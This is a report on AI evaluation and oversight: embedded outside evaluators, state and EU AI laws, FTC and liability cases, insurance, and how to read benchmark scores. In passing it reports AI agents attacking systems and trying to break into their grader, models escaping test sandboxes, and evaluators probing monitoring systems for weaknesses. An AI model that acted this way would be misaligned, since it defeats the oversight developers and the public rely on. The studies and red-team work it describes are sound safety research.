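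A week later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

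| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty's access and reporting terms were still unsettled in October.

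The acceleration report does not show how well this arrangement works. It came out after the six were embedded, but McCandlish described it as a separate project that had begun much earlier, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public. A better test will come when embedded evaluators want to publish something Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

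A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety check, Apollo has to find a document showing this or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

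thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise. OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, which is less than an employee would have. The agreements may still be a first step, since OpenAI calls them a first phase.

### Who could set the rules

Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms so that a developer cannot pick whoever makes the fewest demands. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions that cover access, pay that does not depend on the result, and recusal by anyone with a personal stake. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that also called for protection from retaliation. Under the letter's standard, embedded evaluators should have no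 other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to rule out Faculty at Anthropic. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, promotes outside audits of leading developers and works on how to conduct them.

None of these groups can force a company to do anything. Government institutes have public money and access to classified expertise, but they too have depended on developers' cooperation. Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The decision caused concern within the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to get a new director in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken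 state of government evals*. Late in September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord that includes independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

Some legislators want to create independent verification organisations, licensed groups of experts who would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Laws and bills differ on who would license them. California passed a law in September that lets a state agency approve such organisations, though no developer has to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five. A draft federal bill would make CAISI mainly responsible for licensing, and another would give that role to the Commerce Department and require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. If many states issue licences, developers may shop around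 for the most lenient evaluator. A single federal licence would avoid that, but it would give one administration power over who may evaluate AI companies.

Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body approve the evaluating organisations and check that they still qualify. Lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide which risks require regulation. Otherwise, an evaluator could create work for itself by adding to the list of required tests.

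Evaluators paid by developers have the same conflict of interest as in commercial testing, while full public funding leaves taxpayers with the bill. Kalkar and colleagues consider a fund that collects money and distributes it to qualified evaluators, so that developers don't pay them directly. For example, five developers could each pay $10 million a year into a fund, which would assign an evaluator to each of them. A developer would pay the same amount whether its report was good or bad, and could not move its money to a more lenient firm. The companies could still put pressure on whoever manages the fund.

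Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to one version of a system in one use, and require a new assessment when either changes. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need outside verification. They want these organisations to examine ordinary products as well as the most advanced models, which would create more work for evaluation companies such as Chowdhury's.

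### The case against letting them in

Every outsider with access to a developer's systems gives thieves another possible way in. The most valuable target is the weights, the numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Evaluators can also reduce the risk by testing a model on the developer's own hardware, where they don't need to take a copy of it.

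Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the facts that reveal a risk are often the ones a rival would want. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Employees would probably be less candid with a colleague watching, and METR has asked for private interviews. Such a ban would limit leaks, but it would also prevent the most experienced evaluators from comparing companies.

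Such a ban would cause difficulties because there are so few evaluators. Between 22 September and 5 November, METR published a test of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two parts of Anthropic's risk report, an attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems (with Redwood) and the acceleration assessment. Its president also gave written testimony to the US Senate. If one organisation does this much of the work, any blind spot it has will affect most of what the public learns.

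A small team's approval may also give people more confidence than it should. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs answers in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Suppose there are five serious problems, scattered at random across a company's work, and the evaluators have time to examine a fifth of it. Even if they catch everything in that fifth, the chance that they find none of the five is

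0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

An honest report would then mention no serious problems, and many readers would take this as a clean bill of health.

The objection is weaker when evaluators are looking for faults instead of vouching for a company. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood reported a number of other vulnerabilities at OpenAI after three weeks of the same kind of work.

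## What laws, courts and insurers ask to see

AI companies invited METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators now working inside them. Legislators and courts can demand evidence without a company's consent, and insurers can refuse to cover a company that has no evidence to show. Legislators, courts and insurers rarely run tests themselves, but they decide what a company must be able to show, which gives it a reason to test.

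### Four laws

Four laws now require developers of the most powerful models to test them or to publish how they do so. The three American laws define a "frontier" model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and a "large" developer as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must test or publish | Dates | Maximum penalty |
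|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | New models since August 2025, older ones by 2 August 2027; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Large developers: a safety framework, and a summary of risk tests with each new model. All: incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
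| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also register | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

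Only the European law directly requires a developer to evaluate a model. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk (one that could spread across the EU) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must use state-of-the-art test methods. The law applies wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUbusiness reports a later deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

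The American laws leave the choice of tests to the developer. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe in a framework how it sets capability thresholds, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must then follow that framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't, so promises that were voluntary become enforceable. But a company can weaken its framework, much as Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

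All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that announces a model cannot help anyone build a weapon can much more easily prove the statement was reasonable if it has kept the test results.

### What the European Union postponed

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

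So far the Office has preferred to talk with developers, holding "technical compliance dialogues" since 2025 about how they assess risk. The European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and expects them to continue much as before. They may have improved some companies' tests, but outsiders cannot see the results. The Office may also be too small to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

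A code of practice that accompanies the act goes further than the act. Its safety chapter calls for developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law.

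The part of the AI Act that would affect far more companies has not yet taken effect. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Sellers of these systems will have to test them against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, much as the heating company set its release gate before it saw any results.

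In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadline for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for products moved to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU postponed the deadlines because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that check compliance. Without those standards, a company would have had no agreed way to show, for example, that its hiring software was accurate enough.

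The omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to DLA Piper, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick. But it narrowed the definition of "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that shuts down a boiler when it detects a gas leak would still count, but software that only makes the boiler more efficient would not, so its maker may avoid the high-risk tests.

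The omnibus also created a new reason to test. It bans AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks to get around them. The maker of a general image generator can hardly show this without having people try those tricks and recording how often they work.

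### Checking the paperwork in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

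The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and reviews its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. Suppose a company's framework requires a trial before every release, with 20 novices using the model and 20 working without it. An auditor can confirm that the trial took place and that managers read the results, but the law does not require the auditor to check whether a trial that small could detect a dangerous ability. A vague framework is also easier to comply with, so companies may have an incentive to promise less.

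The audit is still useful despite that weakness, because the auditor has to list material deviations with the company's reasons for them, which would make it harder to skip a promised test quietly. In New York, the new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University and backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced systems itself and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also lists an annual independent audit, but it describes an earlier version of the law. The amended law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require one.

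### Gaps in the American laws

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may leave out important models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws count the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan's figures do too, none of the three laws requires a published risk summary for those models. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

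The duty to report incidents also covers little of what has happened so far. A "critical safety incident" is generally one that causes death or injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. In 2026 several companies' models broke into real systems during tests, but those break-ins probably would not have qualified because the damage was small.

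An incident also counts without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A regulator might argue that the agents that attacked Hugging Face and tried to break into their grader came close to meeting this definition. Developers disclosed that case and others without a legal duty to do so, and the laws would not require them to disclose a similar case in future.

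Penalties differ widely. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, 400 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A state can fine a company for several violations, and New York can add $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file its registration, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These state fines would not worry a company of that size, and public embarrassment and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general are probably the greater threat. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

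There is little evidence yet that these laws have made developers test more. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described the requirements as practices that it and others already followed. So far the law's clearest effect is to make it harder for a company to stop following them. The New York and Illinois duties have not yet begun, and any effect of the Illinois audit can only be predicted until 2028.

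Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Federal action could still undo that standard. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires independent audits of roughly equal strength.

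### Government access before release

The federal government has gained influence over AI model releases, though no law grants it that power. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order specifies that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

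A licence usually means that a company needs permission before it acts, and that an official can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. On paper, the June framework has none of these features. No statute requires a developer to submit a model, and a company that refuses breaks no rule. The argument for calling it licensing depends on what companies can expect to happen. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order. Commerce also withdrew a kind of permission, although it used a power that existed before the framework.

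The lack of a published standard matters more than what the process is called. Licensing systems normally tell applicants what they must prove, as the US nuclear regulator does. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. Without knowing which tests officials run or what result would worry them, a developer cannot prepare the right evidence, and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a political one. The government may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, especially those on cyberattacks and weapons, but it could publish the procedure without the test questions.

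Of all the government pressures, this one has the clearest evidence of an immediate effect, since one company withdrew models and another narrowed a launch. These cases show that officials can control access, but not that anyone tests more carefully as a result. Companies that have to satisfy an undisclosed standard may simply learn to keep good relations with the people who apply it.

### A rule about claims

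Under long-standing US advertising law, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim. This applies to companies that use AI in their products, including the majority that will never train a frontier model. If an advertisement cites a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have at least that much. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule. In deciding how much evidence a claim needs, it considers how much harm a false claim would do, what proof would cost and what experts in the field would consider enough. A claim made without that evidence is deceptive, even if the FTC does not show that the product failed.

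In April 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool used a model trained to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers wanted to check blog posts and other ordinary text. Independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, about what guessing at random would achieve.

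A figure can be accurate for one kind of text and misleading for another. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, Workado's claim relied on the assumption that academic papers resemble the text customers check, which nobody had shown. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, imposed no fine. It bars Workado from making claims about its tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC.

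The FTC had earlier acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". In its complaint, the agency alleged, among other things, that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000.

State officials can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate at which the software invents something that could do serious harm) of less than one in 100,000. After at least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a fine and denied wrongdoing.

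That figure would take an enormous amount of evidence to support. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To get this below one in 100,000, it would need

*n* = 3 × 100,000 = 300,000

summaries without a single severe error. A clinician who took five minutes over each would need 25,000 hours, more than 12 years of full-time work. A language model could read them faster, but if it wrongly flagged only one good summary in 1,000, it would raise 300 false alarms, and clinicians would have to check those as well as a sample of what it passed.

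Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to support its claims. A careful buyer should ask for much the same. The rate could change many times over depending only on who decides which errors are "severe" and whether they count an error that a doctor noticed in time.

These cases changed what two or three companies may say. We don't know whether other companies now test more before they advertise. A company without evidence for an advertised number can comply with the rule by running the test or deleting the number, and deleting it is much cheaper.

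### Who answers for a chatbot

Companies also make claims through their chatbots that their advertising departments have not approved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The actual policy, stated on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

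Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this remarkable and rejected it in February 2024. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one page more than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

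Testing can help a company show that it took "reasonable care." The tribunal did not list what Air Canada should have done, but an obvious start would have been the refund shop's test, asking the chatbot a few hundred questions about fares and comparing the answers with the airline's own policy. Evidence of such a test might not have defeated this claim, since good testing can miss a wrong answer, but without any evidence the airline had little to argue.

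The amount was small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But chatbots rarely give a wrong answer only once. If a chatbot talks to a million customers a year and gives one in 1,000 of them a wrong answer worth C$650, the company could owe C$650,000 a year.

Air Canada's first visible reaction to the decision seems to have been to withdraw the chatbot. Ars Technica, a technology news site, looked for it on the airline's website shortly afterward and could not find it. Withdrawing a system is sometimes the right response to a risk nobody has measured, but this apparent withdrawal makes the ruling weak evidence that liability leads companies to test their systems.

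### What insurers will cover

Companies normally insure themselves against such claims, but in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products the policyholder sells. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

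Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. They also fear that many claims will arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 to a chatbot's mistake. The expected cost is $1 million a year either way:

1,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $1 million

If the mistakes are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in a typical year and almost never more than 20. But if all 1,000 companies rent the same model and one faulty update causes every mistake, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Testing each customer's chatbot separately doesn't reduce that second risk, because they could all pass in March and fail together after an update in April.

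Other insurers sell coverage for AI risks that the large ones want to avoid. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, if the share of questions a chatbot answers correctly drops from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. The insurer needs to know how well the system performed at the start, so a test score becomes part of the contract.

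The score then has to be precise enough to settle a dispute over money. Each measurement needs about 70 questions for the gap between 95% and 85% to exceed the margin of error, and about 1,100 for the gap between 95% and 93%. The two sides would also need to agree on the questions, the grader and the harness, since each can move a score by more than two points.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, links insurance to testing more directly. It launched in July 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and advertised cover of up to $50 million for companies that meet it. The standard covers areas such as security, data protection and reliability. At least every three months, outside testers must attack the agent and check whether it invents answers or misuses tools. An independent auditor issues a certificate that lasts one year. The voice AI company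 ElevenLabs announced in early 2026 that it had insured its agents this way.

Insurer-backed testing has a good precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on millions of American appliances. It began in 1894 with money from insurers who were paying for fires caused by electrical wiring. An insurer that certifies a bad product pays for the damage, so it has an incentive to test carefully that evaluation companies paid by AI developers lack. That incentive weakens if the company that writes the standard sells policies for a commission while another company carries the risk.

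Unlike an appliance, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, an agent can change whenever its vendor replaces the model or an engineer edits the prompt. The heating company's upgrade, which sent nine emergencies to the wrong queue, could have happened the day after a quarterly test. The next AIUC-1 test would have found the fault, but the company would have had a valid certificate in the meantime.

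It is hard to tell how much all this has changed practice. The exclusions exist, but insurers have published no figures on how many policies contain them, and few companies have obtained AIUC-1 certificates. ElevenLabs shows that some sellers will undergo regular outside testing to get cover. It is still only a prediction that insurers will ask most businesses for test results at their next policy renewal, and companies that sell the certificates have a financial interest in making it.

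### What companies tell investors

Investors also rely on claims about AI. A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a document describing its business and the main risks. Investors who lose money can sue if the document misstates or leaves out something important, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The banks that manage the sale are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to ask the company how it knows its claims are true.

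Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae. Even if both figures are accurate, a reader could be misled by taking them as measures of the company's overall progress, which METR estimated was only about twice as fast as before.

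The filing also disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next model, which gave investors grounds to sue if the company had invented or exaggerated it.

American authorities have already acted against claims about AI that a simple count would have disproved. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold software for taking drive-through orders, without imposing a fine. Presto had claimed that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but staff had to step in on the vast majority of them.

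In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did the work by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Investors could have tested that claim by watching how Nate processed a few dozen orders.

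These cases punished companies for false statements, and lawyers now have examples to show their clients. No study has measured whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies test more before they file, but it certainly makes them list more risks. American law shields publicly traded companies from lawsuits over many of their predictions, but not in a first sale of shares, so a company going public has good reason to list every risk it can think of. These lists seldom include probabilities, so an investor who wants to know how often Claude takes unauthorised actions will learn more from the model's system card.

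## How claims about capability and reliability are made now

When a developer releases a model, it makes claims about it in a launch post and a system card. The launch post presents the scores the developer wants people to remember. The system card, which can exceed 200 pages, describes the tests behind those scores and the model's known risks. Corporate buyers, insurers and regulators now read these documents, and a false statement in one can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so developers have more reason than in 2023 to explain how they got their scores.

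### What to ask about a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for people who read launch posts, treats a score as the output of a function:

score = *f*(model, settings, harness, scoring)

A change in any of the four can change the score. A reader also needs to know how far the score could move by chance, what it cost, and who chose to publish it. That makes eight questions:

1. Which version of the model ran, and at what effort setting (the control for how long it reasons before answering)?
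2. What harness and grader did the test use, and did rival models get the same ones?
3. How many tasks did the test have, and how many times did the model attempt each?
4. How large is the margin of error?
5. What did a task cost in money and time?
6. Could the model have seen the answers in training, or looked them up during the test?
7. Who ran the test?
8. What did the developer leave out?

### Three launches

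OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. Including its system card, it was about 100 pages long, and its best-known claim was that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The table compares it with two launches from autumn 2026, counting each launch post together with its card.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Change since 2023 |
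|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and effort | Raw or finished model; no effort setting existed | Best score across effort settings | Effort named, but rivals' effort can differ | Mixed |
| Harness | Number of worked examples in each prompt | Set-ups differ between models on at least one test | Same harness on some tests, different tasks on another | More detail, harder comparisons |
| Tasks and runs | Each final exam once | One-attempt and four-attempt rates on a security test | Task counts for large security tests | Better |
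| Margin of error | Single figures in the main tables | Single figures in the main table | Single figures for the main scores | Little |
| Cost | None | Minutes per task on a computer-use test | Dollars per task at several effort settings | Much better |
| Contamination | Text search of the training data | New version of one test | Anthropic's previous card lists a blocklist for one search test | Different methods |
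| Who ran it | OpenAI, with outside help on the bar exam and one safety test | OpenAI; outsiders tested alignment | Anthropic; outsiders tested before release | Better for safety than for capability |
| Left out | Model size, training data and training method | The weaker result on fresh tasks, from the opening paragraph | Several scores for a rival; what result would trigger a threshold | Mixed |

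A model's name is now a less precise description of what was tested. In 2023 OpenAI could describe what it had tested as either the raw pretrained model or the finished assistant. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A score for Fable can therefore include another model's answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis indicates this by labelling its entry "Max, Default Fallback".

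How often this happens depends on whether sessions or test tasks are counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Anthropic expected the filters on an earlier version, Fable 5, to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found fallback in about 8% of its tasks. Both figures can be right, because the units differ and a benchmark may contain more questions that look dangerous than ordinary sessions do.

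Differences in effort settings also make scores hard to compare. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's launch comparison on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 ran Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". Fable scored 49.1% and Carbon 41.1%. Some of that gap may come from the settings, although more effort does not always help, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh. Developers also make mistakes about settings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on one test from maximum to high. It recorded the correction in a dated changelog at the front, which is good practice.

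A test can also change while keeping the same name. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June, when the index combined ten tests. Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* uses version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine. The two scores are not on the same scale, so their similarity doesn't show that there was no progress in those five months.

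GPT-4's harness needed little explanation, because on most tests the model just answered questions. Agents have made fair comparisons more difficult. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with rival general-purpose models in the same harness, according to an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Using the same harness is the right approach, but it isn't the usual one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic explains that rivals' figures generally come from their own publications or public leaderboards. For Fable 5.2, it also warned that laboratories had used different tasks for the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench.

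GPT-6 Astra has a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* repeats VentureBeat's caveat that some systems on that test had features such as persistent memory and others did not. Engadget gives Astra's score as 98.6%, while OpenAI's launch page gives 99.9%. The difference may come from another configuration or a later update, but readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

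To check whether GPT-4 had seen exam questions during training, OpenAI picked three stretches of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for them. It then scored each exam with and without the questions it had found and published the lower result. It also dropped BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, after discovering that parts of it had got into the training data. Searching for exact text misses paraphrases and translations, but OpenAI checked the exams systematically and explained its method in enough detail for others to criticise.

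An agent that can search the web may find answers that were never in its training data. Anthropic's September card therefore includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that its models may answer with web search. For Astra, OpenAI instead rebuilt ExploitBench from recently published software flaws. A new test deals with every kind of leak, while a text search finds only copied text. But new tests take work to build, so developers are unlikely to make one for every benchmark in a launch table.

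Outside organizations have gained a larger role in testing safety than in testing capability. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 but did not have access to the final one. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the institute and by Apollo Research. For capability, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, and buyers who want independent scores have to go to companies such as Artificial Analysis or Vals.

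### How much of a gap is chance

The standard error, which Vals reports for its benchmarks, is easy to work out for a pass rate. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the result is 70%, plus or minus roughly nine points.

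Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both. Suppose one passes 70% of 500 tasks and the other passes 73% of a separate set of 500. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.73 × 0.27/500) ≈ 2.9 points

and the margin is about 5.6 points, nearly twice the gap. It would take about 1,740 tasks for each model before a three-point gap stood clear of the noise.

This arithmetic shows which claims from the November launch are well supported. Anthropic had its models search for 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable with fewer restrictions, found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the gap is about seven times as large and chance can't explain it. In another test, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened isolated sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios,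 most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The drop from 21% is real, but the results don't show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, because the margin of error is more than a point either way.

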